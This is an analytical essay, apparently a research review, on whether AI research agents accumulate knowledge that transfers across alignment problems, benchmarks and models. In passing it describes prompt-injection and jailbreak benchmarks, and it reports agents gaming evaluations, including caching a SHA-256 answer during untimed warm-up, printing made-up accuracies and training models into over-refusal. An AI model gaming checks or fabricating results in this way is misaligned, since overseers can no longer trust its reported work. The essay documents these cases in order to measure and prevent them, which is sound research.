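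Each dataset had an out-of-distribution test with different problems from the training data. The code test, for instance, used harder ones. Shortcuts ordinarily fail on such tests, but these kept working, probably because the researchers had built the tests in the same way as the training data. When several language models answer a harder problem, the most frequent answer can still be a good guess, and each model still has a recognizable style.

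An unseen test is useful only if the pattern that a method may have exploited no longer holds in it, and the observer does not know in advance which pattern that is. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents optimize on several domains and datasets, then testing their ideas on entirely new datasets. For the programming task, an observer could also collect solutions from models that did not contribute to the original data.

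Transfer tests also miss ideas that the search rejected. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small April models, which lacked the necessary ability, but these methods might work on stronger models. The best method from a search on small models can therefore transfer well and still be worse than what the same agents would have found on the large model.

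### The August methods on held-out benchmarks and larger models

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimized against, but on different material. For deception, the agents worked on models that say false things under pressure, so a test in which someone tells the model to lie would not have qualified.

Some held-out tests were closer than others to the tests the agents climbed on. For power seeking, the agents climbed on some of the text-adventure games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and the held-out test used other games from it. For hallucination, the held-out test used a new dataset, and the model had to judge whether a summary agrees with its source. For prompt injection, the format changed as well. The held-out benchmark, InjecAgent, hides malicious instructions in the output of tools that the model uses as an agent.

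The winning methods beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, which is unlikely to be luck. If the methods had no effect there, each would have about an even chance of beating it, and ten out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 experiments. But beating the untrained model is a weak test, because a method can pass it with a transfer ratio of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues then trained larger models with the agents' methods and again found gains on the held-out benchmarks for all ten failures. These models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the original targets. In four cases the larger model also came from a different developer. The power-seeking method, for example, went from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. The methods also made the larger models safer in almost all Petri audits.

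This is good evidence that the methods do not depend on one particular small model. It is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers had already used the same held-out benchmarks to choose the methods. The new model is also still small, at 14 billion parameters. The August runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and on the Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint do not show whether these methods transfer to larger models, because agents searched for new methods on those models directly. If a developer has to repeat the search for every new model, the pipeline is repeating local optimization, however good each result is.

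### A team that climbed only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether this transfer came from optimizing for several benchmarks at once. They had a team work on prompt injection and optimize for only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, which inserts an extra instruction into the text a model is supposed to process. They then retrained the target model, Qwen3.5-2B, with the winning method and scored it on three benchmarks the team had never optimized for.

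Two of the three benchmarks use attacks that players wrote for an online game called Tensor Trust. In the extraction attacks, players try to make a model reveal a secret password, and in the hijacking attacks, they try to make it grant access without the password. The third benchmark is InjecAgent.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (climbed) | 70.9% | |
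| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% | −0.17 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% | 0.03 |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% | 0.98 |

In their text, Chen and colleagues discuss only the two Tensor Trust results and conclude that the team had found something specific to the surface of one benchmark. That conclusion is too strong, because their chart also includes InjecAgent, where the method kept practically all of its gain. None of the gain carried over to the two Tensor Trust tests, and the average ratio across the three unseen tests was 0.28.

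A plausible reason is that Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both put the malicious instruction inside material that the model is processing for someone else, so a model that learns to ignore commands in such material will do well on both. In Tensor Trust, the attacker talks to the model more directly. If this explanation is right, the agents found a real defense against one kind of attack, which would be worth keeping with a note about its limits.

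It is safer to read the negative figure for extraction as no transfer than as evidence that the method did harm. The benchmarks in the study had about 200 questions on average, and two scores from 200 questions each can differ by up to about 10 percentage points by chance. If the untrained model started at 50%, −11.9% of the headroom is a loss of about 6 points.

The InjecAgent result also limits what the main experiment can show, because InjecAgent was its only held-out benchmark for prompt injection. Anyone who tested this method only on InjecAgent would have seen nearly perfect transfer and missed both failures. This is less of a risk for the methods from the main runs, since the agents also had to make progress on Tensor Trust, but each of the ten held-out successes is still based on one test.

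Using more unseen tests makes it much less likely that a narrow method will look general. Suppose a method works on a third of all reasonable tests for a failure. It will pass one randomly chosen test a third of the time, but it will pass three independent tests only once in 27 times. The tests have to be different in kind, because three benchmarks that all hide instructions in documents would count as little more than one.

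### Three jailbreak teams and the cheapest way to transfer

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimized for a different benchmark of harmful requests (HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT). Together they proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453 of them, and 405 of those passed the checks on capability and on refusals of harmless requests. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT.

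The researchers then scored each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not seen. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, because scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other two. Someone who used only one of these benchmarks, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing an improvement.

The winner of the main jailbreak run, whose team had optimized for HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench together, improved on StrongREJECT. That fits the researchers' advice to let agents optimize for as many benchmarks as possible. But the comparison with the single-benchmark winners is loose, because the main team had five agents instead of eight and the single-benchmark winners faced a different set of unseen tests. A proper comparison would give equal teams one, two or four benchmarks and score all the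 winners on the same new benchmarks.

A method can also transfer well by making the model refuse too much. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so it would have an excellent transfer ratio between jailbreak benchmarks. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80% of the headroom, compared with 29% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%. The observer therefore has to repeat the checks for lost helpfulness and ability on every new dataset and model.

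### How well human improvements transfer

A low transfer ratio is less damning if human researchers' ideas carry over no better. The best record of this concerns the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. Over the next three years, researchers proposed many modifications, usually with experiments showing an improvement, but few came into general use.

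In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 Transformer variants in one codebase. They trained each in the same way, mostly at about 223 million parameters, and tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function (a simple operation inside each layer), or changes that made the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful ones came from the same codebase, which suggests that success depended partly on details of the code.

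Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or poorly chosen settings could explain the result. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tested 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer's loss was still lower, at 2.182. They conclude that many of the modifications probably do not transfer, and they recommend trying new modifications in several unrelated codebases and on varied tasks, with settings fixed as far as possible.

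The same thing happened with newer ideas. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 later modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, measuring average accuracy on 12 tests. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of these two broke down in all three attempts.

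Their results also show some agreement between model sizes. All seven modifications that had looked at least slightly helpful on the smaller model helped on the larger one, and two clear failures failed again. But the ranking changed. Softpick, which changes how the model weighs earlier words, fell from first place to sixth, and the combination QK-Norm + GeGLU rose from seventh to first. All the comparisons on the larger model, which had 3 billion parameters, used the same single run of the unmodified model, so an unusually low score on that run would have made all seven modifications look better. However, repeated runs at the smaller size differed by only about 0.2 points, much less than the seven gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points on the larger model.

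The transfer ratio for Softpick is 0.95/0.93, or about 1. For QK-Norm + GeGLU it is 1.69/0.34, or about 5, which shows only that the gain on the smaller model was too small to measure properly. An alignment pipeline should therefore test its top five or ten methods on the larger model, not just the winner, since the method that works best there may have ranked lower in the search.

The August methods did well by this standard. All ten still improved their held-out benchmark on a larger model. But the comparison favors the agents, because they started from models with an obvious fault, while researchers usually test a Transformer modification against a design that many people have already improved.

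### Small-model changes in Karpathy's autoresearch

Agents have produced a cleaner example of transfer between model sizes. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, an agent for improving the training code of a small language model. It is a greedy hill-climber, like the one in the FML-bench comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes, found on a 12-layer model, to a model with 24 layers. According to VentureBeat, the time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a saving of 11% on code that Karpathy had considered well tuned.

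The gain is real and useful, but this was an easy kind of transfer. Only the model's size changed, while the code, data and goal stayed the same, much as when Transformer modifications worked in their original codebase. The 11% gain is the combined effect of all the changes, so finding out which ones carried over would require removing each in turn from the larger model and measuring the time again. The search measured prediction quality and the final test measured hours, so these figures do not give a transfer ratio.

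Karpathy's plan for larger efforts is to let many agents tune small models, then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. After a few dozen of these tests, the operators would also know what share of small-model gains carries over at each increase in size, and whether the agents are getting better at proposing changes that carry over.

### Improving published models in the sciences

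*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows how agents can do well on many problems without finding anything that carries over from one to the next. The study gave four agents the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks, with tasks such as forecasting the carbon stored in forests or detecting dead trees in images. Each agent had 12 hours and eight graphics processors per task. It saw only training and validation data, and a separate agent scored the result on hidden test data.

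This separation was necessary because, in a pilot with the original code and data, the agents had gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favorable part of the test set. With the hidden test, auditors found no cheating, and at least one agent beat the published model on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by an average of 10.4%, but the average drops to 5.4% without two benchmarks that had large gains.

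Gains on hidden examples from the same benchmark are the easiest kind of transfer in the table above. They show that the agents did more than fit the validation data. The agents did much the same things on each benchmark: they adjusted learning rates, enlarged the models, swapped in newer components and added variations of the training data. These techniques work in fields as different as astronomy and ecology, but the agents knew them before they began. A pipeline can therefore succeed on a broad range of new problems without having learned anything from the earlier ones.

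Zhong and colleagues then wrote three short instruction documents to counter weaknesses they had seen in the agents' work, such as settling into small adjustments. With these documents, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. The average for OpenAI's Codex, for which the researchers had only adapted the instructions, rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. Codex gained 3.7 percentage points and Claude gained 9.7, a transfer ratio of 0.38. In relative terms, both nearly doubled their results, so the ratio is close to 1. The observer should choose between percentage points and relative gains before seeing the numbers, since either ratio could be reported as the main result.

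The average also hides failures. The instructions helped Claude on 18 of the 20 benchmarks and Codex on 12. With the instructions, on a problem about the flow of power through electrical grids, Claude's improvement rose from 64% to 91%, while Codex went from a gain of 5% to a loss of 13%. The results show that a few pages of text can be useful for many problems and for more than one model. They are not evidence that the agents accumulated anything, because people wrote the instructions.

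### Whether the pipeline will use the finding again

A method that works on several different unseen tests and on a larger model is a general finding that other researchers can use. But the pipeline that found it may never use it again. In the August experiment, the matched true and false prompts that worked against deception might also have helped against sycophancy, but the agents working on sycophancy couldn't see the deception team's results.

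An observer can measure how much such a separation hinders the research by trying the winning technique for each failure on the other nine. That makes 90 combinations, or 270 training runs with three random seeds each. At half an hour per run and $3 per processor-hour, the training would cost about $400. The observer would also have to adapt each technique to the new failure. Suppose the deception technique closed 15% of the headroom on sycophancy without any search, where the best method closed 26% after more than 200 attempts. The pipeline would then have had a good starting point in its own records. Only a comparison of persistent and reset runs can show whether its agents would have found it there and saved attempts.

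## Compare agents that keep their experience with agents that start afresh

The most direct test of accumulation is to run two copies of an agent through the same series of problems, letting one keep its experience and resetting the other before each problem. Neither copy has any experience on the first problem, so a difference in their results shows only how much identical runs vary by chance. From the second problem onward, a consistent difference must come from what the first copy kept.

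### Three measurements on each problem

Qin and colleagues score both copies on hidden test data and compare them in three ways:

- The score of the first valid solution shows how much an agent's experience helps before it has learned anything about the new problem.
- The area under the best-so-far curve rewards good solutions and early ones.
- The final result is the score of the solution that the agent selects when its time runs out.

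The area is the average, over the whole time budget, of the best score so far:

area = (1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the budget, and best(t) is the highest hidden score among the solutions submitted by time t. best(t) is zero until the first valid solution arrives. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a gain is the difference between the two copies' values (persistent minus reset), multiplied by 100.

Suppose both copies have 30 minutes.

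| | Persistent copy | Reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| First valid solution | 0.70 after 6 minutes | 0.60 after 12 minutes |
| Better solution | 0.80 after 18 minutes | 0.80 after 24 minutes |
| Area | (12 × 0.70 + 12 × 0.80) / 30 = 0.60 | (12 × 0.60 + 6 × 0.80) / 30 = 0.40 |

The persistent copy scores 10 points higher than the reset copy on the first solution and 20 points higher on the area, but no higher on the final result. The reset copy's late start accounts for 12 of the 20 points, since its area would have been 0.52 if it had submitted the same first solution after 6 minutes instead of 12. A large area gain can therefore mean little more than that the persistent copy already had working code.

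### Five agents on half-hour tasks

In November 2026 Qin and colleagues published results for five agents on nine families of machine learning tasks. Each family has three to five tasks that share some structure but not an answer. In one family, the agent predicts five different outcomes from the same table of data. In another, it looks for formulas that become simple after a change of variables, and one task contains a cubic term that breaks the symmetry agents can use in the others. Other families involve forecasting electricity use and road traffic. The researchers replaced the names of well-known datasets with neutral labels to keep agents from recalling published solutions. Each agent had 30 minutes per task, and its results cover the 32 tasks left after excluding the first in each family.

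| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent / reset | First-solution gain | Area gain | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents started faster with their experience, but the reset copies caught up. The persistent copies' average lead in the best solution found so far was 24.0 points after a quarter of the time (seven and a half minutes), 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. The early lead needs careful interpretation because each of the five reset copies took longer than seven and a half minutes, on average, to submit anything valid, so many of their scores were still zero.

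Sonnet 4.6 is the only agent that ended clearly better, and most of its gain came from two of the nine families. It gained 41.2 points on the formula tasks and 18.5 on one set of energy forecasts. Its average gain over the other seven families was 1.2 points.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether experience helped the agents improve a solution once they had one. They started each curve at the first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score. No agent kept an advantage, and the differences ranged from −0.2 to −3.2 points. This control slightly disadvantages a copy that starts higher, because it has less room to improve. Still, Sonnet's two copies improved on their first solutions by almost the same amount, 4.2 and 4.1 points, which suggests that its experience helped at the start and then stopped helping.

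In one example, a forecasting task, Sonnet recognized the structure of the previous task, reused its whole training program, refitted the components and dropped one that no longer worked. Its first solution had an error of 0.53, while the reset copy finished with an error of 0.60. The agent had carried over a working program and a procedure for adapting it, but it had found no deeper relation between the two datasets.

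An accurate lesson can also do harm. Opus 5 missed a deadline because it had launched a long experiment before saving any solution, so it wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. On a later task, it made only two submissions and scored 0.978, while the reset copy made eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were competing for the same machine, which may explain part of the difference.

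The area gains are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times, only for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its area gains varied by up to 7.14 points. They call this variation small relative to the average effects, but two of the five agents gained less than 7.14 points and Opus 5 gained barely more. The large gains of Kimi and Sonnet are less uncertain. Final results varied by at most 0.75 points.

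Accumulation also requires the benefit of experience to grow. On three families with artificial data, four of the five agents had a larger lead on every later task than on the first. This shows only that some experience is better than none, since no agent has any on the first task. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 was given the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points better than with a fresh start, so the benefit stopped growing after four tasks. Its final result was slightly worse in all three cases, and after six tasks its area was 31 points lower. Each figure comes from one run.

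These tasks are very short compared with alignment work. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes on one family, the final gain from persistence shrank as the time increased. A saving of a few minutes would hardly show in a 48-hour search like those in Anthropic's August experiment. But each failed method there takes half an hour of training, so notes that kept a team from repeating twenty failures would save ten hours of processor time. Nobody has measured whether experience with one alignment failure can rule out methods for another.

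### Notes from an unrelated series

A persistent copy has old code, a long conversation and perhaps some real findings that a reset copy lacks. To isolate the effect of the findings, Qin and colleagues ran a separate experiment on one family of energy forecasts. Every task began with a fresh session, and only the agents' summary cards could carry over from earlier tasks. One group received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, another received cards from an unrelated series, and a third received none.

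Relevant cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points over no cards and GPT-5.4's by 5.0, but unrelated cards raised them by nearly the same amounts, 14.9 and 4.8. Without the unrelated cards for comparison, the result would have looked like a success. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, relevant cards made almost no difference to the final result compared with none.

So the specific findings from earlier tasks made no measurable difference to the final scores. The unrelated cards may have done so well because they contained good general practice. In the example that Qin and colleagues print, they came from other forecasting problems, on weekly health data and daily exchange rates. Reading any notes may also prompt an agent to work more carefully. Or the runs without cards may have been unlucky, since the experiment covers only four tasks per agent.

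Relevant cards improved the first solution of three of the four agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points compared with unrelated cards, but reduced the area for the same three. For example, on solar power data, a GPT agent got the idea from its cards to model a daily pattern and then correct the remainder. It noticed that the pattern repeated about every 288 readings, not every 96, and adjusted the model. Its first error was 0.54, compared with 1.41 for the agent with unrelated cards, but by the end the gap had narrowed, with errors of 0.41 and 0.48.

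On another task, Sonnet 4.6 read 21 cards that seemed to describe the exact dataset it was working on. It adopted the kind of model they recommended, instead of treating the cards as a hypothesis as the GPT agent had. Sonnet had a valid solution after 9 minutes instead of 21 minutes, but its final error was 0.588, worse than with unrelated cards (0.543) or no cards (0.538).

### Erasing experience in the middle of a task

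Li and colleagues measured how much an agent depends on what it has learned so far in a task by erasing that experience mid-run. One copy of the agent continued normally, while the other kept only the current solution. They compared the next version each copy saved, because an agent that keeps working can rediscover what it lost.

Averaged over 32 tasks, six of the seven models scored higher on the next version when they kept their experience, by up to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 lower on average, pulled down by a few unfinished versions that scored zero, but it did better with the experience on 17 tasks and worse on 10.

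Individual runs show that an agent's memory can help or mislead it. GPT-5.5 had learned that one way of sorting numbers scored poorly and had moved on, but the copy without memory went straight back to it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and given it up. The copy without memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and outperformed the original. A record of a failed approach should therefore include how thoroughly the agent tested it.

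A large effect here is not evidence of accumulation, because a pipeline that only optimizes for one benchmark after another also needs its notes while working on each one. It is more informative to compare how much notes help on the same problem with how much they help on the next. LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest gain from its experience within a task, at +0.145. When it carried written lessons to new tasks, its average score fell by 0.021. The two experiments measure different things, a single next version in one and three complete runs in the other, but we would expect this pattern from repeated optimization.

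### Lessons that helped and lessons that misled

Li and colleagues had models carry written lessons from one source task to others in the same broad category. DeepSeek gained the most, at 0.093, while GPT-5.5 gained 0.063, GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 and Claude Opus 4.7 gained practically nothing. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 0.017, the largest loss in the main text. LongCat lost slightly more, but that result appears only in the appendix.

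DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about working carefully by checking the constraints, verifying each result, and going back to the last good version if a change fails. In one task it had to choose training data for a small model. A test with only 50 questions made a useless change look like an improvement, and DeepSeek spent six rounds trying to reproduce the improvement. In its notes, it advised future runs to measure the noise in a test before trusting any score. On a new task, about running a language model efficiently for many users, these notes raised its average score by 0.26.

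DeepSeek scored zero on 13 of its 57 runs on the new tasks without lessons, and on none with them. Raising those 13 scores to 0.4 would by itself have increased the average by 0.09, nearly the whole gain. The lessons may therefore have worked mainly by preventing complete failures. That is useful, but a second set of such lessons would probably add much less, since there were no zeros left to prevent.

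Opus 4.7 learned on its source task that storing results for reuse saves time. It then applied this for six rounds to a program that counts the edits needed to turn one text into another. Most of the text pairs occurred only once, so there was little to reuse, and storing results only slowed the program down.

Gemini's case is more worrying for alignment research. It had recorded a trick, "semantic mocking", as a transferable lesson. On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, it calculated the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the saved answer once timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, although the function was no faster. Across all 19 tasks, Gemini's best scores rose by 0.003 on average; without the gain on this one, they would have fallen by about 0.03. A shared memory can therefore spread a way of cheating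 as easily as a real finding, and the cheating will look like a benefit of memory in a comparison of persistent and reset runs unless someone checks how the persistent runs got their scores.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of passing on experience. Three models gained 0.035 on average with written lessons, but lost 0.007 when they could instead browse all the files from the earlier task. Writing the lessons apparently helped separate the useful parts from the rest.

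But lessons did not transfer well between models. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 from its own lessons and lost 0.012 with LongCat's. LongCat did worse with GLM's lessons than with its own, although GLM is the stronger model. This covers only one pair of models, but it bears on the requirement that others can use a finding. If a pipeline's notes help only the model that wrote them, much of their value may be lost when that model is upgraded.

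### A harness that improved itself on three tasks

An agent's experience can also go into its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its working memory. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise LongCat-2.0's harness over four rounds, based on watching that model work on three tasks about making software faster. The revisions added a few general rules, including that the agent should find out what the scoring program actually rewards, try a larger change when its score stops rising, and restore its best version before finishing.

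The researchers then froze this harness and tried it elsewhere.

| Where they used the new harness | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tasks on which Opus 4.8 developed it | +0.12 |
| Other software-speed tasks, same model | +0.06 |
| Software-speed tasks with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated kinds of task | No clear gain |

The transfer ratio is 0.5 for similar tasks and 0.25 for another model. The rules produced no clear gain on unrelated tasks, even though they sound applicable to any research problem, so an observer cannot tell from a lesson's wording how widely it applies. The first rule also needs monitoring in an alignment pipeline, because an agent that studies what a scorer rewards may find either an honest improvement or a loophole.

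### Agents that read one another's papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gave agents an archive modeled on the preprint servers where scientists post papers. A "laboratory" of cooperating agents had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the 500 math problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. For each new paper, the laboratory read five human-written papers and five of its own earlier ones. Over 40 papers, the best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory could not read its own papers, the best accuracy stalled between 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers.

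A gap of more than four points is unlikely to be a fluke, since three further runs with the archive averaged 77.4%. But all 40 papers dealt with the same benchmark, and agents without the archive had to start over on it with every paper. The experiment therefore shows, as the mid-run erasure did, that hill-climbing works better with memory. It doesn't show whether the papers would have helped with a different problem.

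The best prompting method carried over to some extent. With GPT-4o mini, it raised scores by 8.0 points on MATH-500 and by an average of 5.6 points on three tests of science, medicine and general knowledge, a transfer ratio of 0.70. It helped other models less, and average accuracy on MATH-500 across five models rose by only one point.

Schmidgall and Moor also ran three laboratories that shared an archive. Accuracy passed 76% after seven papers, compared with 23 for one laboratory, and the best result was 79.8%. The three laboratories wrote 120 papers in total and cost about $280, three times the $92 for one laboratory. The main benefit of sharing was speed, since the best result was only 1.6 points higher, or eight more problems solved.

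Some papers in the archive reported results that no experiment had produced. A component that repaired faulty code would sometimes delete the core of a method and leave a placeholder, and some programs simply printed plausible accuracies. People had to check the code and output by hand before Schmidgall and Moor could report a figure. A false result does more damage in a shared archive than in an isolated run, because later agents may build on it.

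### How to store what a run has found

Two pipelines with the same findings can differ in how well they use them. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested this by changing one part of an agent's memory at a time. They used three OpenAI models on 10 machine learning competitions and 50 tasks in writing fast GPU programs. In the simplest version, the agent saw only as many recent attempts as fit in its context window.

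The first comparison tested two ways of giving the agent its history of attempts. One gave it a short digest of every attempt and let it open the full record of any it chose. This improved results by 8.6% on average over the simplest version and ranked first for every model on both benchmarks. The other gave it a single running summary of all older attempts, which improved results by only 0.3%. Both used about 12,000 tokens, but the digests covered 42 separate attempts on average, while the summary became vaguer as the run went on.

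The second comparison concerned lessons. Keeping a library of them improved results by 2.1% over having none. Deleting lessons the agent had not used in five attempts added 4.1%, merging similar lessons added 2.2%, and turning successful ones into permanent rules added 3.0%. Merging could blur the conditions under which a lesson applied. Permanent rules could stay in place after the solution they came from was no longer in use, which was also the problem with Opus 5's three-minute rule. In one run, deletion left 31 lessons at the end instead of 312.

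Tam and colleagues emptied the library before each new task, so their results apply to memory within one problem. Deleting unused lessons may be a poor rule across problems, because a lesson about false statements may go unused throughout a search on prompt injection but be needed in a later one on deception. It would be safer to hide unused lessons from the agents but keep them in an archive they can search when a new problem begins.

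*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with this more permanent kind of memory. The agent stores reusable lessons separately from dead ends and records why it abandoned each dead end. At the end of a session, it writes a handover note with the current state and next steps. It also keeps each line of work as a separate version of the code, so it can return to any of them. Épi set 120 records in mathematics, most of them for packing shapes into a small space. These records show that the whole system works, but Huang and colleagues give no results for the same agent without its memory, so we don't know how much the stored lessons contributed.

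### The forum and the literature review in the August experiment

The closest evidence from alignment research comes from sycophancy runs in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up. Removing the shared forum lowered the best result by 6.2 points. In a second pair of runs, both without internet access, the best method closed 29.4% of the headroom with a literature review and 20.7% without one.

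Like the forum comparison, this one has a single run per version, which is too few to settle it. A rough formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a true difference four times out of five:

runs per version ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between identical runs and d is the difference. If s is 7 points, the observer needs about 20 runs per version to confirm the forum's 6.2-point difference and about 10 to confirm the literature review's 8.7-point difference.

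Even with enough runs, these comparisons would not show whether the pipeline accumulates knowledge, because none of the runs received anything that agents had learned from a different failure. The forum shares results among agents working on the same failure at the same time, and the literature review contains what people had already published.

A larger comparison in the same study comes somewhat closer. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human researcher's idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that a head start fades, though the inherited ideas were often weak. An agent might keep more of its lead if it inherited a method that had already worked well on a related failure.

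### A design for alignment problems

To test for accumulation, an observer could choose six problems that one small model handles badly, for example sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Using the same target model throughout prevents differences between models from hiding what carries over from one problem to the next. A team of five agents, assigned to one of four arms, works through all six problems and makes 150 attempts on each.

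| Arm | What the agents receive from earlier problems |
|---|---|
| Reset | Nothing |
| Persistent | All notes, code, logs and forum posts |
| Findings only | Short cards with claims, evidence and limits |
| Unrelated findings | As many cards of the same length, from agents that worked on something else, such as faster graphics programs |

All arms use the same research model and start with the same literature review. They should have no internet access, because the methods from the August experiment are public and a reset team could look them up. Each arm must have no access to the other arms' cards.

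With six different orders of the problems, every failure can appear once in each position and directly follow every other failure once. The observer can then also see whether experience with sycophancy helps more with deception than with prompt injection.

The observer should record the first score, the area under the score curve and the final result, as Qin and colleagues do, but measure the area over attempts instead of minutes. The observer should also count how many attempts a team needs to reach half of what reset teams finally achieve on the same failure. Each run's winner should get a fresh score, as in the comparison with random search, but here also on a held-out benchmark. If persistent teams lead only on the benchmarks they optimized against, they may have learned to exploit the scorer.

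All four arms are identical on the first problem, so they can share six runs there. The other five positions need 30 runs per arm, which makes 126 runs in total. At the $1,185 per run estimated earlier, the experiment would cost about $150,000. That is expensive but not out of proportion to the roughly $100,000 that Li and colleagues spent on model calls for their evaluation.

If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of 7 points, the average lead of persistent over reset teams has a standard error of 1.8 points. A lead of 4 points would then be fairly clear. Showing that the lead grows would require an increase of about 10 points between the second and sixth problems. The true uncertainty is larger, because one bad lesson early in a series can affect every later run in it.

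The experiment would show accumulation if persistent teams led both on the area and in the final results on held-out benchmarks, and if their lead grew from problem to problem. Teams with only the cards would have to keep much of that lead, which would mean that the knowledge is in a form others can read. They would also have to do better than teams with unrelated cards, which would mean that the content of the findings matters.

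Other outcomes would support more modest conclusions. If persistent teams lead but teams with cards do not, the benefit probably comes from reusable code. If relevant and unrelated cards help equally, the agents have learned good working habits, which may be useful but need not improve with more experience. If a lead is large after 30 attempts but gone after 150, experience saves money without leading to better methods. For instance, if persistent teams reach the same result in 100 attempts instead of 150, each run costs about $395 less.

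The observer can then give the final set of cards to a different model or to human researchers and have them work on a seventh failure. Li and colleagues' results with GLM and LongCat suggest this may be the hardest part of the test to pass.

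## Test whether the results explain and predict anything

A team of agents may need fewer attempts on a new problem just because it reuses old code, even if nobody can say why the code works. This reuse helps, but the pipeline's users can't tell when the code will stop working. An observer can test for understanding by taking a successful method apart to see which part makes it succeed, by checking whether the findings help a reader predict the results of new experiments, and by giving the agents a question to answer instead of a score to raise.

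### What did the work against sycophancy

An ablation removes part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Chen and colleagues ran one for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could propose and repeating the whole search on Qwen3.5-2B. Every method combines training data with a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The simplest objective, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce given answers word by word.

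| What the agents could use | Overall headroom closed | Feedback benchmark | ELEPHANT benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objective, self-made or public data | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning plus one added term, self-made or public data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuning only, unaltered public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning only, self-made or public data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |

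The added term, KL self-distillation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. For example, the copy gets only a question, while the model gets the question and the user's opinion. Training then pulls the model's next-word probabilities toward the copy's, so the model learns to answer as if the user had given no opinion. The best unrestricted method also altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic before the model imitated it.

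The result suggests that good example answers help this model little, and that pulling it toward how it behaves without pressure helps much more. A researcher working on another failure could use this explanation to decide to try the second approach first.

The overall scores exaggerate the contrast because they are geometric means. The third benchmark score, inferred from those means, was about 8% in the top two runs and 2% in the bottom one. An ordinary average would be 36% for the unrestricted run and 13% for fine-tuning with self-made data, a ratio of less than 3 instead of nearly 6.

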